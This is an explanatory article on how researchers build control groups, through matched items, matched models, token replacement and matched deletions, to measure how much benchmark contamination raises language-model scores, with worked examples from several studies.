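# How control groups are built to measure benchmark contamination

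## Why measuring contamination needs a control group

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to score artificial intelligence systems. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, include school mathematics problems, multiple-choice science questions and short programming exercises. Developers publish the percentage of items that a model answers correctly, and other people use these percentages to compare models. This comparison relies on the assumption that the models have not seen the questions before.

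During pre-training, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage in which developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions with good answers. Most benchmarks are public, and their items appear on web pages and in code repositories, so they can end up in the training data for either stage.

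Contamination is the presence of benchmark test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) distinguishes cases where only the question leaks from cases where the answer leaks too. Items that were in the tested model's training data are called exposed items, and the rest are unexposed items. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the problem, compares it to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Real models are more like a third student, who had the key to some of the questions but could have answered many of those anyway, so we need to find out how many marks the key added.

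### What a match in the training data leaves open

Evidence of contamination is easy to find. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave benchmark questions to four public base models, which are models that have only been pre-trained, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same tests with their reference answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the items.

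Qin and colleagues recomputed each model's results with every leaked item marked wrong, and ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55. The leak accounts for that entire 16.6-point drop only if the model could not have solved any leaked item unaided. Its recomputed HumanEval score is 3.66%, which is too low to be a plausible measure of its programming ability. If seeing an item never hurts performance and the probe found all the leaks, the leak added between zero and 16.6 points to the average, and the test cannot narrow that range.

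Developers with access to the training corpus usually search it for text that also appears in the benchmark. Ravaut and colleagues report that OpenAI's check for GPT-3 looked for 13 consecutive matching words, Google's for PaLM flagged an item when at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the corpus, and OpenAI's for GPT-4 compared strings of 50 characters. Each rule flags a different set of items, and a flag does not show how the overlap affected the model's score. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model gains any unfair advantage from an example that occurs once, word for word, in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

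Training on test items does not always raise a model's score measurably. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, planted test items in the pre-training data of small code models and found no significant rise in scores once the models had also gone through ordinary fine-tuning. The effect of a leak can also change between training stages. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), planted GSM8K items made little or no difference to accuracy immediately after pre-training, and a difference appeared only after further training. Singh (2026) stresses in *LeakScale* that whether a model was exposed to test items is a separate question from how the exposure affected its score. A corpus search can answer only the first question.

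### The exposure effect

The quantity of interest has an exact definition. For a test item *i*, the exposure effect is the accuracy on that item after training on it, minus the accuracy that the same training would have given without it:

effect(*i*) = accuracy(*i*, seen) − accuracy(*i*, not seen)

A model might solve an item in nine of ten attempts after training on it. If it would have solved the item in seven attempts without that training, the effect of contamination is 20 percentage points. If it would have solved the item in nine anyway, the effect is zero, however many copies of the item were in the corpus.

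Any one model shows only one of the two terms. Once it has trained on the item, we can't observe what its accuracy would have been without the item. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation in this way, as a difference between two potential outcomes of which only one is observed, although its outcome is the probability that a model gives to a text rather than its accuracy on a test. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it also prevents a doctor from knowing how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. Researchers usually estimate an average effect over a group instead of the effect on a single case, and use a second, comparable group to supply the missing term.

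That second group, which can consist of items or models, is the control group. It is used to estimate the accuracy the model would have had on the exposed items if it had never trained on them. It must be unexposed but otherwise resemble the exposed group in everything that affects accuracy.

To train a control model without a test item, researchers must choose whether to replace that item. If they remove it from the corpus and put nothing in its place, the control model gets less training, whether they count training in samples, tokens or optimisation steps (single updates of the model's parameters). If they replace it, the measured effect depends on the replacement, so an effect measured against random web text isn't directly comparable with one measured against other problems of the same type. The effect also depends on how many copies of the item are in the training data, called its duplication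 count, and is hard to interpret without that number. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, compared an uncontaminated baseline model with models that received test samples at different points in pre-training and in different numbers of copies.

### How comparisons go wrong

Benchmark items do not leak at random, so the exposed ones may have been easier or harder than the others from the start. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and those circulate less. A model would then do better on its exposed items even if it had learned nothing from them. The bias can also run the other way and hide contamination. Developers commonly remove the test items that overlap with their corpus and compare scores on the original and cleaned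 benchmarks. The developers of *IronLLM* (2026), a family of compact models, did this and found that most differences stayed within 2.5 points, so they concluded that contamination had limited impact. They may be right, but if the removed items were harder than the rest, the items' difficulty could offset a real gain from exposure and leave the two scores nearly equal.

Comparing two models on the same items requires a contaminated model and a clean model that were trained alike, except that only the contaminated one saw the test items. This is hard to achieve because the contaminated model may also have trained on more text, or on more text of the relevant kind. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) added test texts to a small model's original corpus, which made the contaminated corpus larger than the clean one as well as different in content. The extra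 volume is trivial when a few thousand short items are added to a huge corpus, but it matters much more when the test items make up a large share of a short training run.

The kind of text a model trains on can matter more than the amount. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, compared three versions each of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 25 text classification tasks. One version received no extra text, one trained on unlabelled text from the same task but independent of the test set, and one trained on the test set's own text, also without labels. The independent text raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the set-up. Replacing it with the test text changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction. Without the version trained on independent text, an evaluator would have attributed the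 whole gain to exposure to the test set, when practically all of it came from training on relevant text. The test text carried no answers, so this was a mild form of contamination, but stronger forms also need a control. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a control of the same type, a model trained on an equally large set of uncontaminated examples of the task.

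An invented example shows how these errors add up. A mathematics benchmark has 200 items. A developer gives a model extra training on 100 of them (half A) and keeps the other 100 (half B) out of the training data. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of this contaminated model and three clean ones.

| Model | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no extra training | 60 | 55 |
| Clean, extra training on general web text | 61 | 56 |
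| Clean, extra training on other mathematics problems | 63 | 58 |
| Contaminated, extra training on half A | 67 | 58 |

Suppose an evaluator knows only two of these figures: 67 for the contaminated model on the leaked items, and 55 for the original model on items that never leaked. The raw gap is 12 points. But the leaked items, half A, are easier, since the original model saw neither half and scores 5 points higher on A. Scoring both models on half A removes the difference in difficulty and leaves 67 − 60 = 7. The contaminated model also trained for longer. The gap is 6 against a clean model trained on the same extra volume of web text, and 4 against one trained on the same volume of other mathematics problems. Those 4 points, a third of the raw gap, are what the model gained from seeing these particular items.

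Training on the exposed items can also change accuracy on unexposed or rewritten ones, which is called spillover. The table shows none, since the contaminated model scores 58 on half B, the same as the clean model that practised on other problems. If the leaked problems had taught a trick that also helped on half B, and the contaminated model had scored 60 there, the gap between its two halves would have shrunk from 9 points to 7. Subtracting 5 for difficulty would then give an exposure effect of 2 points, when the true effect is 4. Here the error makes contamination look milder than it is, and carefully matching the difficulty of the items won't reveal it.

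Before training any model, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote in their analysis plan for *CleanScore* that exposure to one arithmetic item may help a model on related unexposed items. They therefore treated differences between exposed and unexposed items within a model as diagnostics, not as causal estimates. The statistical results in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) assume no such spillover. The paper states this assumption explicitly and scores held-out items alongside the exposed ones so that large violations can show up.

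### Matching items and matching models

Researchers can build a control by matching items or by matching models. Matching items means comparing groups of items within one model. The training is the same for every group, but the items must be equally difficult and the unexposed ones must be free of spillover. Matching models means comparing two models on the same items. Difficulty is then the same for both models, but their training must agree in volume, in kind of text and preferably in the order of the data. Two runs of the same recipe also differ somewhat by chance, so one pair of models may not be enough. The choice between the two methods often depends on cost. Anyone who can query a finished model can compare items within it, while an uncontaminated version of a large model requires a second training run that few people outside its developer could pay for.

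The two kinds of matching can be used together. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small model, Pythia-160M, with 200 reading-comprehension items mixed in and another 200 held out. They paired every contaminated run with a clean run that matched it in tokens, updates and order. When they planted only the answers, the exposed items differed from the held-out ones by 0.19 standard deviations on a score based on the model's prediction error. The clean model, which had seen neither group, showed nearly the same gap. The difference between the two gaps was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Without the clean run, the gap in the contaminated model could have been mistaken for an effect of contamination.

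Researchers have built control groups in several ways. Some overwrite part of the clean text with test items, so that the contaminated and clean models train on the same number of tokens. Yang and colleagues remove one random sample from the corpus for each test item they inject. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) instead deleted every row of a corpus that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark, selected training data again up to the same budget, and retrained the model. Researchers can also randomly choose which test items a model sees, so that the seen and unseen items are equally difficult on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Two models can each train on the half of the items that the other does not see, which gives every item a seen and an unseen result. When retraining isn't practical, evaluators paraphrase each original item or change its numbers or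 structure, and treat the new version as unseen. Or, after training, they sort the test items by whether they appear in the corpus and look among the unseen ones for a group that resembles the seen ones.

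## Replacing clean text so that both models train on the same amount

Suppose a clean model trains on 100 million tokens of web text, and researchers want to know how much a leaked benchmark of one million tokens would raise its score. They could add the benchmark to the corpus and train a second model on the 101 million tokens, but that model would then have trained on 1% more text than the clean one. With 50 copies of the benchmark, it would train on 50% more text and, at the same batch size, take 50% more optimisation steps. The gap between the two models' scores would therefore include the effect of training on more text.

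Replacement separates the two. For every token of test items that goes into the corpus, a token of clean text comes out, and both models train on 100 million tokens. If *D* is the size of the clean corpus, *T* the size of the test set and *R* the number of copies, the contaminated model trains on:

- when researchers add: *D* clean tokens and *RT* test tokens, *D* + *RT* in total
- when researchers replace: *D* − *RT* clean tokens and *RT* test tokens, *D* in total

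Replacement creates another problem, because the contaminated model now trains on less clean text than the control model. With 50 copies, the model in the example loses half of its web text, which may make it weaker. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all the clean text and giving the control model *RT* extra tokens from the same task, such as mathematics problems that are not in the benchmark. Both models then train on the same clean text, the same total number of tokens and the same kind of added text.

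| Design | Clean text | Total text | What the gap in scores contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add test items | Same for both models | Larger for the contaminated model | Exposure, kind of text, extra volume |
| Replace clean text with test items | Smaller for the contaminated model | Same | Exposure, kind of text, loss of the displaced text |
| Add test items to one corpus and other text from the same task to the other | Same | Same | Exposure to these particular items |

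### Early studies that added test items

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) pre-trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, then repeated the training with test items added. One version included only the input text of those items, and another also included the prompts and answers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) rose from 9.07 to 9.78 with the text alone and to 11.45 with the answers. On SST-2, a benchmark for classifying sentences as positive or negative, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 54.9% with the text alone, but only to 51.0% with the answers.

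The SST-2 gain is hard to attribute to benchmark exposure because the researchers added 67,349 sentences from film reviews to the training data and did not replace them with other text for the control model. The gain may have come from training on film reviews in general, which would also explain why including the answers did not help. A control model trained on other reviews could have shown which explanation was right.

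A single copy adds a trivial amount of training text, but the amount grows with the number of copies, which went up to 20 in this study. On three of the four benchmarks, scores rose at first and began to fall at around ten copies. By 20 copies, some were below the uncontaminated model's score. More training text would normally raise scores, so the repetition itself probably lowered them.

Two years earlier, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, had also added test items, but they took both scores from one model, so the amount of training text could not contribute to the difference. They pre-trained BERT on English Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment instead of two. The mixture included 1,000 labelled test items and left out another 1,000. After fine-tuning the model on the task, they subtracted its accuracy on the unseen items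 from its accuracy on the seen ones.

With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, this difference grew with the number of copies and reached almost 40 points at 200 copies. Adding copies also lengthened the training run, so training volume is constant for comparisons within one model but varies between models.

Magar and Schwartz also held the count at 100 copies and varied the amount of Wikipedia text. In the smaller version of BERT, the difference was 2 to 6 points with little clean text and shrank as they added more. At 600 million tokens it was below one point on SST-5, although the model was still 15 points better at filling in the label of a seen item than that of an unseen one. In the larger version, a difference appeared at 300 million tokens and grew to between 2 and 4 points as they added more text. The effect of the same 100 copies can therefore depend on both the amount of clean text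 and the size of the model.

### Swapping text within a fixed budget

The translation study *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* used replacement at a much larger scale, with models of one billion and eight billion parameters and a budget of 325 billion tokens. The researchers first searched the training mixture for their test examples, found about 10% of them, and dropped those from the tests. They then trained a clean baseline model at each size. For each of 42 kinds of contamination, they resumed training from a saved checkpoint of the baseline with the same settings, overwriting fewer than 5% of the examples in a batch with test items.

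Branching from a checkpoint saved more than half of the compute. It also makes the comparison better controlled than two separate runs would, because the contaminated and clean models share their starting weights, all training before the branch and most of their data after it.

The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. When the leaked items included both the source sentence and its translation, the one-billion-parameter model gained up to about 9 points and the eight-billion-parameter model up to 30. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Leaking only the source sentences, or only the translations, had smaller and less consistent effects.

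Even when both models train on the same number of examples, these gains could come from extra translation practice rather than exposure to the test items. Test sentences with professional translations are good training material, and translations made up only 5% of the original mixture. The researchers capped the number of replacements to keep that share roughly constant, but if the displaced examples were mostly ordinary prose, the contaminated model still got some extra practice. They therefore also tested both models on the following year's test set, which neither had seen and where extra practice should also help. For fully leaked pairs, the gain on the leaked test set was up to 26 BLEU points larger than the gain on the new one, so most of the largest gains came from having seen the test items.

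Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, write the replacement into their recipe as a formula:

clean tokens = total tokens − copies × tokens in the test set

The test set is MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That budget included up to 3,162 copies of the test set, and web text filled the rest.

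At high duplication counts, the benchmark copies may leave very little clean text. The smallest model trains on 680 million tokens, and 316 copies of MATH take up about 440 million, or nearly two thirds. For the largest model, they take up about 6%. Losing most of its web text could have lowered the smallest contaminated model's score and hidden part of the effect of exposure. But models of this size had hardly any ability on MATH to lose. Those that had never seen the benchmark solved at most 0.04% of its problems in rephrased form, so nearly everything the contaminated models scored must have come from exposure.

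Accuracy stayed close to that of the clean models with up to ten copies, then jumped to the maximum at around 100. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference solutions, which changed at much lower copy counts. They fitted a curve to the clean models' prediction error and extended it to estimate the lowest error that any amount of clean training could reach. Almost every contaminated model had an error below that estimate, including those that had seen a single copy. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation from five small models, with one training run for each combination of size and duplication count. A single copy also made the solutions more predictable without making the models noticeably better at producing correct answers.

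### Giving the control model text from the same task

Replacing web text with test items still changes the kind of text a model trains on. Dubey also removed this difference, by comparing models given extra pre-training on independent text, extra pre-training on test text, or none. For each task, such as sorting news articles by topic, Dubey drew *n* independent texts, *n* test texts and *m* labelled texts at random. After any extra pre-training, Dubey fine-tuned every model on the same *m* labelled texts and had it classify the same test texts.

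Dubey repeated the procedure with 20 to 100 fresh draws per task, depending on *n*, and evaluated 81,000 fine-tuned models in all. With *n* = 500, the average differences in accuracy over the 25 tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Model and number of labelled texts | Independent text minus no extra text | Test text minus independent text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *m* = 50 | +3.5 | +0.48 |
| BERT, *m* = 100 | +6.1 | −0.16 |
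| GPT-2, *m* = 50 | +4.6 | −0.08 |
| GPT-2, *m* = 100 | +3.9 | −0.21 |

In the top row, leaving out the independent-text model would make the whole 3.98-point difference look like contamination, but about seven eighths of it comes from training on 500 texts of the right kind. The remaining 0.48 points are probably noise, because Dubey reports 16 such differences across all settings, of which seven are positive and nine negative, and 0.48 is the largest.

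Since no labels leaked, the experiment cannot measure the effect of leaked answers, and in the studies of BERT and of translation the large effects came from items that leaked together with their answers. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* classifies training on unlabelled test inputs as transductive learning, in which a model may use the test inputs but not their labels, and does not count it as contamination.

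To check whether the models had trained too little on the test text to absorb it, Dubey gave GPT-2 two passes over the text instead of one. Its training loss fell by 20% on average, and its accuracy fell below that of the model with no extra text, which is a sign of overfitting. Accuracy fell by the same amount whether or not the text came from the test set.

Dubey also trained Mistral 7B, a newer and much larger model, on 100 unlabelled prompts, each with a text, an instruction and the list of possible categories. The model then answered the test prompts without any labelled training. Training on prompts raised its accuracy, but training on the test prompts themselves raised it no more than training on other prompts did. The difference was positive in 12 tasks and negative in 13. Mistral's original training data may already have included some of these public datasets, which would make any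 difference harder to see.

The Mistral experiments also show that a model can train on test text without a measurable effect on its score. On the news-topic task, a published statistical test for contamination correctly flagged the model that had trained on the test text (*p* = 0.015) and did not flag the one that had trained on independent text (*p* = 0.33). The two models' accuracy did not differ significantly.

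Independent text is the right control for measuring what the test items themselves contributed, but an evaluator choosing between two models may also care about the 3.5 points. Dubey points out that if one developer trained on a benchmark's unlabelled text and another did not, the first developer's model might do better on that benchmark without being any better in real use. Part of that advantage would be inflation, even though it wouldn't come from seeing the particular test items.

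*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* used a similar control for leaks that did include the answers. The study split each of five summarisation and question-answering datasets into three equal parts: a training part, a test part and an in-domain part, which held other examples of the same task. GPT-2 Large continued pre-training on either the test part or the in-domain part, mixed with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and was then fine-tuned on the training part. The study repeated each run with three shuffles of the data.

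Both versions usually beat a model that had only been fine-tuned, often by a wide margin. The two versions scored about the same, with most differences within one standard deviation, so in-domain text helped about as much as test items with their answers. This agrees with Dubey's result and extends it to items with answers, but three runs per setting could easily miss a small effect. GPT-2's original training data is also not public, so the control model may have seen some of the test items before the experiment began.

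In a second matched comparison from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the test part and another on the training part, which is the same size, in effect replacing a whole clean fine-tuning set with test items. The model trained on the test part was clearly ahead of all the others. The fine-tuning that followed the leak in the other runs probably explains much of the contrast, since Yang and colleagues' code models also showed no significant gain when ordinary fine-tuning followed the leak.

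### When training volume outweighs the leak

A comparison in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how large the volume effect can be in a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, separately on three sets of worked solutions. The first set had 15,000 clean samples, the second had 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks (13,735 samples in total), and the third had 1.2 million clean samples. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. The average also includes a sixth benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

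| Training samples | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean | 50.81 | 21.67 | 29.17 | 34.01 | 77.50 | 42.47 |
| 13,735 including the benchmarks | 58.52 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 44.49 | 77.50 | 53.27 |
| 1.2 million clean | 63.70 | 60.00 | 62.50 | 37.50 | 92.50 | 61.18 |

The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher on average than the control trained on a clean set of similar size. The clean set was slightly larger, so extra volume can't explain the gain. But the model trained on 80 times as many clean samples, 1.2 million, scored 18.7 points higher than the same control. An evaluator who had only the 1.2-million-sample model for comparison would find the contaminated model 7.9 points behind, and might conclude that the leak did nothing or even did harm.

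On some benchmarks, however, the leak raised scores more than training on 1.2 million samples did. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the leak added 10.5 points and the 1.2 million samples added only 3.5. The contaminated model also beat the 1.2-million-sample model on GPQA-Diamond. On AMC 2023, a school competition, the leak added nothing, even though the model had trained on all 40 problems three times. These benchmarks are small (each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points), which makes individual results less reliable than the averages.

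### What equal volume leaves open

Even when two models train on the same amount of text, the comparison depends partly on which clean text the test items replaced. If researchers replace other mathematics problems with mathematics test items, instead of replacing random web pages, the contaminated model loses relevant practice and the measured effect will be smaller. Researchers face the same choice when they delete clean samples from the corpus instead of overwriting them, and when they replace samples in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, for instance, they have replaced 500 of 10,000 samples with semantic duplicates, which have the same content or solution as a test item but different wording.

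"The same amount" also depends on the unit. Schaeffer and colleagues match tokens, Dubey matches texts, and Wang and colleagues roughly match samples. In one of Dubey's tasks, detecting spam emails, a message at the upper quartile of length is more than four times as long as one at the lower quartile, though the models read only the first 256 tokens of each. Random draws even out such differences on average. The differences need not even out in the reasoning comparison, because the leaked and clean samples come from different sources and a single worked solution can run to thousands of tokens. Matching samples keeps the number of optimisation steps equal when each batch holds a fixed number of samples, but if the software packs several texts end to end into fixed-length sequences, matching tokens does. Dubey ran the Mistral experiment both ways and found no exposure effect in either.

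The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, usually falls during training on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. Adding test items lengthens the run and so changes the learning rate throughout. In the recipe of Schaeffer and colleagues, the batch size and the peak learning rate also depend on the total number of tokens. If they had added 316 copies of MATH to the smallest model's corpus instead of replacing web text, the formula would have raised the batch size by about 14% and the peak learning rate by about 7%. Replacement keeps the batch size and the learning rate schedule the same for both models, but it does not determine where on the schedule the test items fall.

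The position of the leaked items in training matters, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. Magar and Schwartz inserted the items in the first, middle or last third of pre-training. Early items gave a difference of up to 17 points between seen and unseen items after fine-tuning, and late ones gave none. Late items had more effect when the learning rate was kept constant, so part of the pattern came from the falling rate. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* reports the opposite order for its larger models. In German-to-English translation with 100 copies, an early leak produced a spike of about 70 BLEU, which shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps or so. A late leak produced a smaller spike but a bigger advantage at the end of training. Some of the disagreement may arise because only Magar and Schwartz fine-tuned their models before measuring the difference.

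Spreading the copies evenly through training gave the largest final gains in the translation study. It is also closest to how a real leak would occur, because developers normally shuffle their data. Many contamination experiments instead train a finished model a little further on test items, which puts the whole leak at the end. Even with a perfectly matched control, such an experiment measures the effect of a late leak, and the same items scattered through pre-training could have a larger or smaller effect.

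The measured effect of contamination also depends on when training stops, not just on the number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed and extended training to as much as 16 times the usual budget, always with fresh web text. The clean models got better at predicting the MATH solutions, and the heavily contaminated ones got worse. Extra training began to hurt at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter model, but at a single copy in the 93-million-parameter one. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the prediction error on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more.

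## Removing equal numbers of corpus samples

Planting test items in a corpus shows the effect of a leak of a chosen size. But a leak already in a developer's corpus has its own mixture of copies, formats and positions in training. To measure its effect, the developer can delete the documents that match the benchmark, retrain the model from scratch, and see how far the score falls.

For a model trained without the contaminated documents, a model whose corpus lost the same number of other documents is a fairer comparison than the original model. The original trained on more text, so part of any drop in benchmark score could come from the smaller corpus.

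Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 2,000 match test items. One new model trains on the corpus without those 2,000. Another trains on the corpus without 2,000 documents drawn at random from the other 998,000. (Drawing from the whole corpus would remove about four of the matches.) The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Training corpus | Matching documents | Other documents | Total | Accuracy (%) |
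|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 | 64.0 |
| Matches deleted | 0 | 998,000 | 998,000 | 61.0 |
| Random others deleted | 2,000 | 996,000 | 998,000 | 63.8 |

Deleting the matches lowers the score by 3.0 points compared with the untouched corpus. Deleting any 2,000 documents lowers it by 0.2, so the remaining 2.8 points are due to the matches themselves. The corpora in the bottom two rows differ in the same way as a clean corpus and one in which test items have replaced clean text.

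The correction for having less data is tiny when researchers delete 0.2% of a corpus, but it can be most of the result when they delete a third. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and identified the roughly 32% of training images that the classifiers had memorised most strongly. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, but removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6, so only about 0.8 points came from losing those particular images.

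In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran a deletion experiment without this control. They chose trivia questions and deleted every document in the web corpus C4 that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, about 30% of the corpus. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remainder and compared it with one trained on all of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

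The retrained model took 30% fewer training steps, which Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge made it slightly worse overall. To account for this, they looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but a weaker model would do worse on those too. The two models scored about the same on questions with few relevant documents, but that doesn't rule out a general handicap, because both did poorly there and had little accuracy to lose. A model trained on C4 minus a random 30% would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the shorter training. The experiment concerned facts, not leaked test items, but deleting a benchmark's matches raises the same problem.

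### Equal counts, unequal training

In the example above, suppose matching documents average 300 tokens and other documents average 900. Deleting the 2,000 matches removes 600,000 tokens, and deleting 2,000 other documents removes 1,800,000. The model whose corpus still contains the matches therefore trains on 1.2 million fewer tokens than the other model, a difference of only 0.13% of the corpus.

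With 300,000 matches, the imbalance is serious. The full corpus has 720 million tokens. Deleting the matches leaves 630 million for the clean model, while deleting 300,000 other documents leaves 450 million for the contaminated one. Both models train on 700,000 documents, but the contaminated model gets 29% less text. If the software packs documents end to end into batches of one million tokens, the contaminated model also trains for 450 optimisation steps instead of 630. Its shorter training could then hide a real benefit from the leak.

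Average document lengths can differ this much. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* applied two rules for choosing training text to the same web corpus, DCLM. Under one rule, which favoured short documents, it took about 300 million documents to reach 70 billion tokens, or roughly 230 tokens each. The other rule kept 126 million documents with about 227 billion tokens, or about 1,800 each. A search for benchmark matches is also a selection rule, so the documents it finds may be longer or shorter than average.

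The deleted documents also differ in subject from a random sample. Pages that quote mathematics problems tend to discuss mathematics, so deleting them removes useful lessons along with the test items, while a random deletion removes mostly recipes, news and product pages. The usual cleaning methods make this worse because they discard whole documents, even a long tutorial with one leaked question. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) drops a document if any paragraph, ignoring very short ones, exactly matches evaluation text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) looks for runs of eight matching words and also removes the whole document if its match score is high enough.

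In Dubey's experiments, other text for the same task produced nearly all the gain that a benchmark's own text did, which suggests that the subject effect could be large. If a comparison with random deletion shows a fall of three points, some or most of it may come from losing mathematical text in general.

### Matching the deleted text more closely

Researchers can easily correct for the difference in length by matching the number of tokens removed instead of the number of documents. They delete random documents until they have removed as many tokens as the matches contain. In the first example, that means deleting about 667 documents of 900 tokens, against 2,000 matches of 300 tokens.

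If the corpus is larger than the training budget, researchers can also train each model on the same number of tokens, drawn from whatever text remains after the deletion, so that other documents replace the deleted ones. Comparing against a model trained on the untouched corpus then controls for the amount of training text, but not for its subject matter. The budget can't exceed the size of the reduced corpus, or the model trained on that corpus will train on some documents more than once.

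To control for subject, researchers can delete related documents that contain no test items. For each page that matches the benchmark, they would remove one of similar length on the same topic, ideally from the same source. Both models then lose similar material, and the gap between their scores comes much closer to the effect of the test items themselves. However, it is hard to find related pages that contain no test items. The K2-Horizon developers point out that their search will miss paraphrased or translated items. If the control deletion happens to remove some of these, the contaminated model loses some of its exposure to the benchmark. Any that remain in the other corpus give the supposedly clean model some exposure. Both errors make the measured effect smaller.

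A crossed deletion avoids the search for related pages. Researchers divide the test items at random into half A and half B. They remove the matches of half A from one copy of the corpus and the matches of half B from another, and train a model on each. Both models lose pages about the same benchmark, and about equally many of them if the benchmark is large. Every item also has one model that could have seen it and one that could not. The estimate averages two differences:

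effect = ½ [(accuracy on A with A's matches − accuracy on A without them) + (accuracy on B with B's matches − accuracy on B without them)]

Suppose exposure raises a score by 4 points, and the model trained without B's matches is 1 point better at everything. It will lead by 5 points on half A, and the other model will lead by 3 on half B. The average lead is still 4, because the general advantage raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount.

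Crossing complicates removal because a page that reprints the entire benchmark contains items from both halves, so researchers would have to cut out individual passages instead of deleting the page. Each model also still trains on half of the leak, and spillover from that half could raise its accuracy on the other half.

*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) describes a related design that adds test items to the training data instead of deleting them. The researchers split each benchmark at random and trained one model on each half, keeping the other training data the same, to remove differences in ability and subject. In one setting, the model trained on the half used for evaluation scored 60.6 on it, while the model trained on the other half scored 43.4.

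The position of the deleted text also matters. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, removed text mainly from midtraining, a stage between the bulk of pre-training and fine-tuning, because memorisation was expected to be strongest near the end of training. The studies of planted items disagree about whether it is, but if the matches come mostly from one stage, the random deletions should come from that stage too. Deleting a document can also shift all later text within the packed training sequences. Magnusson and colleagues recommend keeping the training order the same where possible, since models may be affected more by what they saw recently.

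### Pruning the training images of CLIP

The clearest use of equal-sized deletions comes from image models. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify a photograph by choosing the caption that fits best, without training on labelled examples of the task. It does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of about 51,000 drawings of objects from ImageNet's categories. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether it did so well because its training data already contained very similar drawings.

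There was reason to suspect that near duplicates in the training data had raised CLIP's accuracy on the test drawings. About 3.1% of the drawings had near duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web, but only 0.04% had any in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 35% of the drawings correctly when their closest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when there was a near copy. But these figures come from different drawings, and the ones that people copy around the web may be easier to recognise.

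So Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data. They first removed redundant images from LAION, which left 199.8 million. Next they used another CLIP model to turn every image into a list of numbers, and measured how similar each training image was to its closest match in the test set. They then deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images in three ways:

- near pruning, which deletes the most similar images first
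- far pruning, which deletes the least similar first
- random pruning, which ignores similarity

They trained CLIP from scratch on each resulting collection for 32 passes over the data. At any given size, the three models trained on the same number of images for the same number of steps.

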